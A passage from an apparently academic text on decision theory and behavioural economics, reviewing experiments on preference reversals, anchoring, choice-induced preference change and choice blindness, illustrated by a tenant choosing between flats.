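- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Suppose a safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a risky bet offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the risky bet pays $3.94. Someone chooses the safe bet, but would sell it for as little as $3.90 and would not sell the risky bet for less than $7. If each bet is exactly as good to her as its price, her preferences form a cycle. She prefers the safe bet to the risky one, values the risky one the same as $7, prefers $7 to $3.90,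 and values $3.90 the same as the safe bet. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose from six such pairs, with imaginary payoffs, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students (73%) priced the risky one higher. Students rarely chose the risky bet and then priced the safe one higher, and 83% never did. Indifference doesn't explain these reversals. Students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged about 3 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

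Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random slips could be responsible. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, r the chance of a slip when choosing and s the chance of a slip when pricing. She will choose the safe bet but price the risky one higher with probability

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

and do the opposite with probability

(1 − p)(1 − r)s + pr(1 − s).

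If p is one half, as the even split in choices suggests, these two probabilities are equal. In the experiment, the first pattern made up 42.5% of answers and the second 3.1%. No values of p, r and s fitted the results of this experiment or the next two.

One of those later experiments used real money and only 14 students, who made every choice and named every price three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic also gave the students a reason to name honest prices. After a student named a price for a bet, a roulette wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. Asking for more than the bet was worth to him could only make him miss a good offer. Even so, six students priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one, and five did so sometimes. One student chose a near-certain 400 points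 over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times, yet he priced the near-certain bet at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. Careless mistakes are unlikely to produce the same contradiction three times in a row.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and players bet their own money, mostly in chips worth five or ten cents. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report that players who had chosen the safe bet later priced the risky one higher in 185 of 229 cases (81%). Players who had chosen the risky bet later priced the safe one higher in 25 of 255 cases (10%).

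The players also said how much they would pay to avoid bets that would lose money on average. Their answers help to rule out the explanation that people asked high prices for risky bets because they wanted to keep and play them. Someone who wanted to play would offer little to get out of a bad bet. Yet in 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the riskier of two bad bets, they later offered more to avoid it than to avoid the safer one. This result is less secure than the first because the analysis left out about a third of the pairs of bad bets, mostly those where a player priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

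Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott described the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts that they listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier research, one of which was that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They raised the incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and ran the sessions themselves. The reversals persisted. Another economist, Reilly, put the money at risk on the desk in front of each participant in 1982, and found somewhat fewer reversals but still a substantial number. (Experimenters later eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.)

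### Why the risky bet gets the higher price

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else. The safe bet nearly always pays its $4, so it needs little adjustment. The risky bet needs much more, and people don't adjust enough. When people choose between two bets, they don't have this starting point, and the chances of winning and losing count for more.

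Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and 66 students, gives good evidence for this. The larger the risky bet's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more students priced the risky bet higher (r = 0.55), but the relative size of the prize did not affect how many chose it (r = −0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the risky bet had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when it had the smaller one. Some people also described the process in interviews. One defended his price for a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning by saying he had asked for less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was also much less than half, he admitted he had considered the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

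In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a way to tell whether a preference reversal comes from cyclic preferences or from how people price the bets. Suppose a person chooses a safe bet over a risky one, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the risky one at $8. The experimenter then asks her to choose between each bet and a sure $6, an amount between her two prices.

| Risky bet or $6? | Safe bet or $6? | What explains the reversal |
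|---|---|---|
| Risky bet | $6 | Her choices form a cycle |
| $6 | $6 | She priced the risky bet too high |
| Risky bet | Safe bet | She priced the safe bet too low |
| $6 | Safe bet | Both prices were wrong |

A price is "too high" or "too low" here only relative to the person's choices, which could themselves be the misleading answers. Only 10% of the reversals were cycles among choices, while nearly two thirds came from pricing the risky bet too high. Reversals therefore usually arise because the investigator has combined answers from two methods that give inconsistent results, even though they look like failures of transitivity.

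Slovic attributes the high prices to compatibility. A prize in dollars has more influence on an answer in dollars, because people don't have to convert it from another unit. When the bets offered prizes such as cinema passes or restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility also predicts reversals between options that involve no risk. When people compared $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

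Compatibility does not explain every case. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved, and 67% chose that one. Other participants saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The researchers suggested that people who have to choose look for the option that is better on the most important point, which is easy to do and to justify. Filling in a number forces people to decide how much money a life is worth.

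### Whether there was a preference to report

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes and medical treatments. He compares three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third view fits the research best.

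Constructed preferences are an extreme form of malleable preferences, one of the three explanations for the tenant's cycle. If the question makes her think about mornings on the train, it may create a preference for flat B that she did not have a minute earlier. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, argues that constructing preferences in this way need not be irrational. She accepts that it is a mistake to like a treatment that cures 80% of patients and dislike one that fails 20%, since the treatments are identical. But she denies that people ought to have a complete and stable ranking of everything they might want.

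The experiments with bets show that at least one of the two methods doesn't accurately measure a fixed ranking. This could be because no ranking exists, as Slovic's umpire suggests, but it could also be because a person has one and systematically distorts it when she names a price. The student who forgot about the odds fits the second explanation better. The evidence also doesn't extend to every comparison. The tenant would surely prefer the cheaper A+ to A under any reasonable way of asking.

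### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

A price that depends on something plainly irrelevant would be stronger evidence that people construct their preferences. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported this in six experiments with familiar products and simple pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Before naming a price, people considered an arbitrary number, called an anchor, which in some cases was derived from their social security number. People who considered higher numbers named higher prices.

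Their later prices were still sensible in relation to the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person has the anchor 20 and prices an ordinary bottle of wine at $10 and a better one at $15, while another has the anchor 80 and names $20 and $30. Both price the better bottle 50% higher than the ordinary one, so both would pass a test of consistency. An investigator who saw only one person's answers would find nothing wrong, although the overall level of that person's prices came from a meaningless number. Ariely and colleagues say that this can create an "illusion of order". They also report that the effect did not shrink with experience of the product and was not limited to prices in money.

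Later research has found a smaller effect of anchors. Anchors reliably affect people's estimates of facts, but studies of what people are willing to pay have had inconsistent results, as Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price, weaker than in the early reports. The correlation was stronger when the anchor was not random, and weaker when people were selling.

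Random anchors are the more important test of the theory of constructed preferences, because other anchors can carry information. A shopper who knows little about wine may reasonably take a high asking price as a sign of quality. Another meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers judgments of many types and finds a large effect overall, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. It also finds that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. Li and colleagues found no clear difference with incentives, so their influence remains unsettled. Random numbers probably do shift some people's prices, but by less than Ariely and colleagues first reported.

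### Imprecise preferences

In 2007, the economists David Butler and Graham Loomes offered a less radical explanation of preference reversals. They suggested that people have preferences, but imprecise ones. The safe bet almost always pays $4, so someone might be sure it is worth between $3.50 and $4, but only be able to say that the risky bet is worth between $2 and $8. If she has to put a single price on the risky bet and works down from its $16 prize, she may stop at $7, near the top of her range. Choosing directly between the two bets doesn't push her towards the top of that range, and she may well take the safe one.

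The same is true in the two-weighting model of the tenant's preferences, where she has no preference between A and B unless the rent on A changes by more than 120 euros. If she is asked what rent on A would make the two flats equally good, she could honestly name any figure in a 240-euro range. Her answer may therefore depend on whether the question starts from a high rent or a low one.

On this account, the way of asking matters because her preferences are incomplete, so incomparability and malleability are not always rival explanations. If the account is right, the way of asking should move her answer only within her range, and reversals should be most common where ranges are wide. These limits make it easier to test than the claim that people construct all their preferences on the spot. Attempts to explain reversals using people's self-reported ranges have had mixed results.

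### Stable preferences and noisy answers

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger, Sung and Wincelberg question whether the usual comparison of choices with prices can reveal unstable preferences at all. They show that choices and prices can disagree even when everyone's preferences are stable, if one method is noisier than the other.

Suppose a group of people compare a sure 14 euros with a 50% chance of 40 euros. The prices they state for the lottery are normally distributed around 16 euros, its average worth to them, with a standard deviation of 2. Their choices are noisier, as if they valued the lottery at amounts normally distributed around the same average with a standard deviation of 8. About 16% will then price the lottery below 14 euros, but 40% will choose the sure 14 euros. They seem more cautious when choosing, although nobody's preferences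 have changed. The extra noise moves the percentage towards 50%, where it would be if everyone chose at random.

Researchers therefore should not expect the two percentages to be equal. If preferences are stable, and the noise and the differences between people are each symmetric and unrelated to each other, the percentages only have to be on the same side of 50%. If we assume only that the noise is symmetric, they can differ by up to 50 percentage points.

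O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent studies. As expected from the literature, people were more likely to prefer the safer option when choosing than when pricing in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. But when the test required only that the percentages preferring the safer option in the two tasks be on the same side of 50%, the researchers could reject stable preferences in just 20% of the first set and 12% of the second. The rest were compatible with stable preferences. When the researchers assumed only symmetric noise, they could reject stability in 3% of the earlier experiments and none of the recent ones.

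This test is very lenient, since half of all possible pairs of percentages pass it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would probably pass. Students chose the safe bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time, and 51% is too close to 50% to count as on the other side. But if their preferences were stable, those who priced the risky bet higher must have chosen almost at random, because they took the safe bet 48% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the fairly strong preferences the students reported, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's own slip model excluded it by assuming that people slip equally often whichever bet they prefer.

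Offering people other sure amounts can show whether their choices are noisier than their prices or reflect a different preference. In the example, 40% of people chose the sure 14 euros because their choices were noisy. The share would also be 40% if their choices were as precise as their prices but they valued the lottery at only 14.50 euros when choosing. The two explanations predict different shares at other sure amounts.

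| Sure amount | Choose it if choices are noisy | Choose it if choosing lowers the lottery's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 23% | 1% |
| 14 euros | 40% | 40% |
| 16 euros | 50% | 77% |
| 20 euros | 69% | Over 99% |

An experimenter cannot distinguish the two by asking only about 14 euros, but can vary the amount to find where half the group would switch and compare that amount with the average price.

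The 424 recent experiments allowed this type of comparison because the same people had both made choices and stated values, and each lottery appeared with several different alternatives. Assuming that preferences and noise were normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in 77% of the 84 groups of experiments with one statistical method and 82% with another. These results are compatible with those of the lenient test, which used two percentages from each experiment and could miss a large shift in preferences. The stricter test could detect a much smaller shift because it used each person's answers across several questions.

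The stricter test also found no general tendency to be more cautious when choosing. Choices were more cautious than stated values in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half, depending on the options. They tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount and a lottery with two possible outcomes, but less cautious when the lottery had three. When both options were lotteries with two outcomes, there was no clear direction. These results do not overturn Lichtenstein and Slovic's original finding for safe and risky bets, because the method was different. Participants here stated a single amount that would make two options equally good, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants priced each bet separately.

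The rejections might also have occurred because the statistical assumptions were wrong. The stated values were not symmetric, since the median was $2.77 above the average. A simpler test, which assumed symmetry but not normal distributions, also gave mixed results. It covered people who had valued an option at about the amount they were later offered. If the group's average value was higher than that offer, these people's low values were probably partly noise, so fewer than half should have taken the offer, but 55% did. Noise probably explains much of the gap between choices and prices, but something else seems to be involved, and the direction of its effect varies with the question.

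### Varying the questions about the flats

An investigator can check whether the way of asking affects the tenant's preferences by keeping the flats the same and changing only the question. The investigator first offers her A and B at several rents for A, in mixed order and each more than once, to find the rent at which she switches between them. On another occasion, the investigator asks her what rent for A would make it exactly as good as B. Suppose she switches at about 900 euros whenever she chooses, but always names about 1,000 euros when asked for the rent. The gap is much larger than the variation within either method, so the method itself is probably affecting her answers. If both sets of answers range from 850 to 1,050 euros, noise or an imprecise preference would explain them as well as an effect of the method would.

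Some questions change the options without appearing to. The most someone would pay for a bet is not directly comparable with her choice between two free bets, because paying leaves her with less money than if the bet were free, whatever the outcome. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out that standard utility theory allows preference reversals with buying prices for this reason, but not with selling prices. The investigator should also avoid suggesting a figure for the rent. If the investigator must use a list of rents, the tenant should see it twice, once in ascending order and once in descending order.

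The tenant's cycle came from three direct choices, so a difference between her choices and her prices would not explain it and would only show that her view of the flats is easy to influence. To explain the cycle, the investigator has to vary the choice questions, for example by putting the journey time first in some and the floor area first in others. If the tenant prefers B whenever the journey time comes first and A whenever the floor area does, and gives the same answers when the investigator repeats the questions, the order is a better explanation than random slips. The order is not a better explanation if she wavers just as much whichever comes first.

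## How choosing and experience change preferences

The tenant's preferences can also change even when the questions are worded the same way. She may like A a little more just after picking it over B, and less after a week on the train in January. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of choosing, and economists the effect of practice and experience.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students how much they would like to own each of eight products, including a toaster and a portable radio. He then offered each student two of the products, let her keep one, and asked her to rate all eight again. On average, the students rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower, a change psychologists call spreading.

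Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance attributes spreading to discomfort. A student who takes the toaster has accepted its faults and given up the radio's good points, and she feels better if she comes to think more highly of the toaster and less highly of the radio. Another theory is that people infer their own preferences from their behaviour, as they would a stranger's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, describe a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo but forgets that she was in a rush that day, and so concludes that she must like it.

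Researchers repeatedly found spreading for half a century. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that Brehm's method can produce it even if nobody's preferences change. This happens because ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about a person's preferences that her first ratings missed.

Suppose a student's true liking for any poster is equally likely to be 4 or 6 on a ten-point scale, and each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. She rates two posters 5. Each could be a 4 that she overrated or a 6 that she underrated, so there are four equally likely cases. She then chooses the poster she truly likes more, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally, and rates both again.

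| True liking of the two posters | Chosen poster, average second rating | Rejected poster, average second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of the four cases | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The student rated both posters 5 at first, and her ratings are now a point apart on average. Dissonance theory predicts this gap, but she hasn't changed her mind about either poster.

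Brehm's control group, which received a product without choosing, doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who used such a group usually excluded the choosers who had picked the lower-rated item, about a quarter of them. They couldn't exclude the same kind of people from the control group, because no one in it had made a choice.

Chen and Risen found a similar flaw in an experiment with four-year-olds. The children first chose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally. Those who rejected B then chose between B and a third sticker, C. They took B only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must have one of three rankings, A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and B is above C in only one of them. If the three rankings are equally common, children would choose B about a third of the time even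 if their preferences hadn't changed.

Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that noise produces spreading, but *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that the proof fails in some cases. The result holds when the two first ratings are equal, as in the example. When they are far apart, noise can have the opposite effect. If the student rates one poster 7 and another 3, their true values must be 6 and 4. She chooses the first, and on average her second ratings are two points closer together than her first. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that Brehm's method is flawed, but think the older experiments still provide some evidence because noise does not always produce spreading. This defence is only partial, since most of those experiments used items with similar first ratings.

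### What remains after allowing for noise

Chen and Risen's solution was to have some people choose only after they had rated or ranked everything twice, so the choice could not affect the ratings or rankings. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints and chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places. Among those who chose afterwards, the prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose, which made the choice more important. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among students who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 places among those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06), so choosing may have caused about half of the spreading.

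Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, review other ways to remove the effect of noise. In one experiment, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that had flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen had actually shown meaningless strings of letters, so their choices could not have reflected their preferences. Afterwards they still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them.

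Another design starts with two items that a participant has rated equally. The experimenters pair one with something she likes much more and the other with something she likes much less, so that she will probably reject the first and choose the second. If the analysis includes every participant, whatever she chose, any gap that develops between the ratings of the two items must come from the choices. An experiment with this design also found that preferences changed.

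In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had controlled for the problem, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that selective publication explained it. Izuma and Murayama's earlier estimate, from only four controlled studies, was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in a meta-analysis of studies using the traditional method. So choosing does seem to change how people rate things, but by less than psychologists used to think.

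The effect may not extend to every type of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested it with paid choices between lotteries, such as one with a 32% chance of £4.70 and a 68% chance of £1.50. They first offered people each lottery alongside an obviously worse or obviously better version, so that people would either choose or reject the original. Each of the 586 people analysed then made eight comparisons between an original lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People who had earlier chosen the original lotteries chose them again in an average of 6.05 of the eight comparisons, while those who had earlier rejected them chose them in 6.02.

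Choosing an obviously better lottery involves no sacrifice, so dissonance theory would not predict a change. The result therefore doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, but it suggests the tenant's easy choice of A+ over A would have little influence on her other answers. Her choice between A and B, where she has to give up either space or time, is more likely to affect them.

Even so, this effect is a poor explanation for her cycle. If choosing A over B made her like A more and B less, she would probably also become more likely to choose the cheaper A+ over B, but she chose B. The same reasoning applies to any cycle, because each choice would strengthen the preference it expressed and make a later contradiction less likely. Choosing could instead make a person's answers look more consistent than her original preferences were.

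### Defending a choice one did not make

People sometimes fail to notice that they have received the option they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when they saw the other photograph. After the experiment, they said they had suspected a further 13%. They showed no sign of noticing the remaining two thirds, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

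Participants then saw all the pairs again and made a second choice, with no swaps. They repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap the first time, but only 56.6% of the time when there had been one. When they had shown no sign of noticing the swap, they repeated it 43.8% of the time, so more often than not they chose the face they had first rejected. At the end, they also rated each face separately. Without a swap, the face they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the other, but after a swap it scored only 0.2 points higher.

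Noise cannot explain this difference, because the experimenters chose at random which choices to swap. The 43.8% is less reliable evidence than the overall 56.6%, because people with a weak preference may be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to choose differently the second time.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that such changes can last. They asked 140 people to mark on a scale how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, then showed them four of their answers, two of which a tablet had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. A week later, their opinions had still shifted towards the false answers, especially if the experimenter had asked them to give reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the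 same result, although the researchers mention an earlier study in which changed preferences for faces had disappeared after a week.

Many participants may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured 64 people's pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened after both reported and unreported swaps, and some participants later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time.

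Confidence in the experimenter also affects what people report. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer error during some sessions, and an actor playing the researcher handled it either confidently or badly. Of the participants who had seen him struggle, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had seen him do well and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

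Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it first appeared. Some people may also have chosen the swapped face again only to stay consistent with what they had told the experimenter. This is less likely to explain the political opinions, which people reported on paper a week later.

A false record of the tenant's earlier answer could therefore change her next one. An investigator should write down each answer rather than rely on the tenant's memory. The reasons she gives are also weak evidence that she had a preference before she was asked, because people can give reasons just as readily for choices they never made.

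### Discovering preferences through practice

In 1996, Charles Plott, who had replicated preference reversals with David Grether, proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people facing an unfamiliar task at first act impulsively, with little thought for the consequences. With repetition, incentives and feedback, their choices come to reflect what they want. In a third stage, they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally. If Plott is right, the tenant's cycle may reveal little about her preferences and would probably disappear after she had lived in a few flats.

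An experiment that James Cox and Grether published in the same year seemed to support him. People chose between pairs of bets like those Lichtenstein and Slovic had used, and also bid for the bets in auctions. In the first round of a sealed-bid auction, they showed the usual preference reversals. After five rounds, their bids generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals were about as common in one direction as in the other.

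Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that in repeated auctions for lotteries, people's bids moved towards the price in earlier rounds. They suggested that the market might be changing people's preferences. A lottery with stated prizes and probabilities is worth the same to a person whatever others pay for it, so people should not have learned anything from the market price about how much they wanted it.

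Suppose someone would be willing to pay 6 euros for a lottery if she understood her own preferences. If practice helps her discover this, her bids should settle near 6 euros whether other people trade the lottery at 4 euros or at 9. If she is instead following the market, she will bid less when the price is 4 euros than when it is 9. Her bids might become steadier from round to round either way, so steadier bids alone cannot show that she has discovered a preference.

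People copying market prices could also explain Cox and Grether's result. The safe and risky bets in such experiments pay almost the same on average, so they may well trade at similar prices. Someone who copied those prices would no longer price the risky bet much higher, and her preference reversal would disappear. A defender of Plott could reply that people copy others only while they are learning how to bid, and that a few rounds are not enough to learn. This is possible, but Plott's hypothesis is then hard to test unless its defenders specify how much practice people need.

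Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment provides better support for Plott. People became more consistent over five rounds without market prices or feedback, so practice alone was apparently enough. We still can't tell whether they discovered a ranking they already had or settled on one during the experiment.

### Whether attitudes to risk last for years

If people discover stable preferences, we might expect them to give similar answers years later. Attitudes to risk are the best-studied case. A 2025 meta-analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues covered 358 measures of risk preference and about 579,000 respondents. People's reports of how willing they were to take risks and how often they took them were more stable over time than their choices in tasks such as gambling games. The measures also agreed poorly with one another, so they may not all measure the same preference.

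A low correlation between two tests does not mean that preferences have changed. If the true differences between people have variance T and the noise in each test has variance N, the correlation between the tests will be

T / (T + N),

even if nobody changes. When N is as large as T, the correlation is only 0.5. We can partly separate noise from change by varying the interval between tests. If preferences are fixed and the noise in each test is independent, the correlation should be as low after a week as after ten years. If preferences gradually change, it should fall as the interval grows.

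A high correlation between people's earlier and later answers doesn't prove that preferences are stable either, because it would stay the same if everyone became more cautious by the same amount. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found a shift of this kind in long-running Dutch and German surveys, where people's willingness to take risks declined steadily until about age 65.

These changes are too slow to explain a cycle that appears within an hour. They matter more when a researcher combines answers collected years apart, or uses a person's old answers to predict what she wants today.

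### Different preferences at different times

Suppose the tenant preferred A to B on Monday and B to A+ on Friday. This alone does not show that her preferences are inconsistent. Transitivity applies to the preferences a person has at one time, and she may have satisfied it on both days. Her preferences may have changed between Monday and Friday, just as someone who liked sweet wine at twenty may dislike it at fifty.

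Suppose she values A at v euros a month more than B. She chooses A over B if v is above 0. A+ costs 20 euros a month less than A, so she chooses B over A+ only if v is below −20. No single value of v satisfies both conditions, but v could be 5 on Monday and −25 on Friday, and she would still prefer A+ to A throughout. If she was close to indifferent between A and B on Monday, a fall in v of just over 20 euros a month is enough to produce the cycle.

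If her preferences had changed before the letting agent arrived, the money pump would also fail. She would pay twenty euros in total to swap A for A+ and then A+ for B, the flat she now wants, but she would refuse to pay to return to A.

A change in her preferences over time cannot explain the cycle if she sees her three answers on the same page and says that they all describe what she wants at that moment. It is also an unlikely explanation if the investigator alternates between the two questions about B, asking ten questions in a few minutes, and she always picks A over B and B over A+. She would have to change her mind nine times, by more than 20 euros a month each time and in alternating directions. In that case, something about the two comparisons is probably causing the difference.

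Even when a change explains the cycle, she may have a difficult decision to make. If she signs a two-year lease for A on Monday, she will regret it by Friday. (How to decide on behalf of a person's present and future selves is a separate problem.)

### Whether tastes change or only information

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as fixed over time and much the same for everyone. They attributed apparent changes in taste to changes in prices, incomes, information and skill. For example, a person who listens to a lot of classical music learns to appreciate it, so each further hour gives her more enjoyment. She then listens more, although her underlying desire for enjoyment hasn't changed.

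On this view, the tenant always wanted sleep and free evenings, and changed her mind about the flats only because she learned what the journey was like. The investigator can test this by giving her the timetable and accurate descriptions of the journey before asking which flat she prefers. If a lack of information caused the change, she should prefer B from the start. If she still changes her mind with nothing more to learn, a change of taste becomes more likely.

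Stigler and Becker's approach encourages economists to look for causes they can measure instead of attributing every surprise to a change in taste. But the approach is difficult to refute, because its defenders can redescribe almost any change in taste as a change in knowledge or skill. Choice blindness is an awkward case for the approach because participants who came to prefer the swapped face had learned nothing new about either face. A defender could reply that they had received false information about their own earlier judgement.

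The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always get the relevant information before they choose. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach us things we can't learn any other way. Someone who has never tasted durian can't know from a description what it tastes like. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about, and Paul's main example is having a first child.

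Paul argues that to choose rationally in the usual way, a person must estimate how good each outcome would be for her. She can't do this for becoming a parent, because its value depends partly on what it would be like for her, which she can't know until she has done it. She could ask other parents, but they may differ from her in ways that affect the answer. Even if she could predict that she would be satisfied, this might be only because becoming a parent would change her preferences, and it's unclear why those later preferences should decide the matter now. Paul suggests that she could choose based on whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be like.

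Richard Pettigrew replies that not knowing how much one will value an experience is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5,

and she can compare this with the value of remaining childless. Other parents' experiences help her estimate the probabilities, even though they can't show her what parenthood would be like. Paul objects that a person who relies on such statistics is no longer making an intimate decision from her own point of view.

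Pettigrew's answer seems convincing about uncertainty, since people often have to rely on others' experience, for instance when they choose a medical treatment. But it doesn't settle which of a person's preferences should count if an experience will change them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes giving some weight to a person's past and future values as well as her present ones.

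Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2024), treat how preferences change and how to choose when they might change as separate questions. They discuss whether decision theory can accommodate such changes and compare several models, including one of their own. Separating the two questions is useful to an investigator, who can establish that a person's preferences have changed without first deciding whether her old or new preferences should guide her.

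The tenant's case is easier than that of someone deciding whether to have a child, because the tenant can try the journey for a week before signing anything, while a parent can't return to her old life. If a parent's answers change after she has a child, an investigator should not conclude that her earlier answers were mistaken.

### Looking for drift in one direction

To find out whether the tenant's preferences are changing, the investigator can repeat the questions on several days and vary their order. Suppose she always prefers A+ to A, but between the two questions about B she goes from thinking B is worse than both to thinking it is better than both, or the reverse. Each of these changes produces her cycle only if the two questions come in a particular order, so the order is informative.

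| Order of the questions about B | Her view moves towards B | Her view moves away from B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, then A+ or B | Picks A, then B: a cycle | Picks B, then A+: no cycle |
| A+ or B, then A or B | Picks A+, then B: no cycle | Picks B, then A: a cycle |

If thinking about the flats gradually makes her like B more, she should give circular answers when the question about A and B comes first, but not when it comes second. If she tosses a coin whenever the question is about B, the order should not affect how often her answers are circular. Researchers should therefore ask some of the questions in one order and some in the other to help distinguish these explanations.

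The investigator can also check each day at what rent for A she switches to B. Random variation would move this rent up and down, while a lasting change would move it mostly in one direction. If it rose over five days from 900 to 920, 945, 960 and 985 euros, she would be becoming more willing to pay for A. Five different figures in random order would have only a 1 in 60 chance of rising or falling without a break. After a sudden change, caused for example by a rail strike, the rent would settle around a new level, higher or lower than the one it had stayed close to before.

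Repeated questioning can itself change her answers, because she may come to like the flats she has already chosen or repeat an answer she remembers. An investigator studying many tenants can test for this by questioning some of them only on the last day. If their answers resemble the first-day answers of the tenants questioned every day, but not those tenants' last-day answers, the questioning probably caused the change. If both groups give similar answers on the last day, something outside the questionnaire is a more likely cause.

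## Asking people whether their inconsistent choices were mistakes

If the tenant's answers still form a cycle after these checks, the investigator can show her the conflicting answers side by side and ask what she wants to do about them. She might realise that she counted the travel pass twice and choose A+ over B after all, or she might say that she meant every answer and doesn't mind the cycle. Researchers have run revision tests like this since the 1960s, letting people change their answers, the rule that the answers break, both or neither. Most of these tests used lotteries because the idea came from an argument about them.

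### How Savage changed his answer

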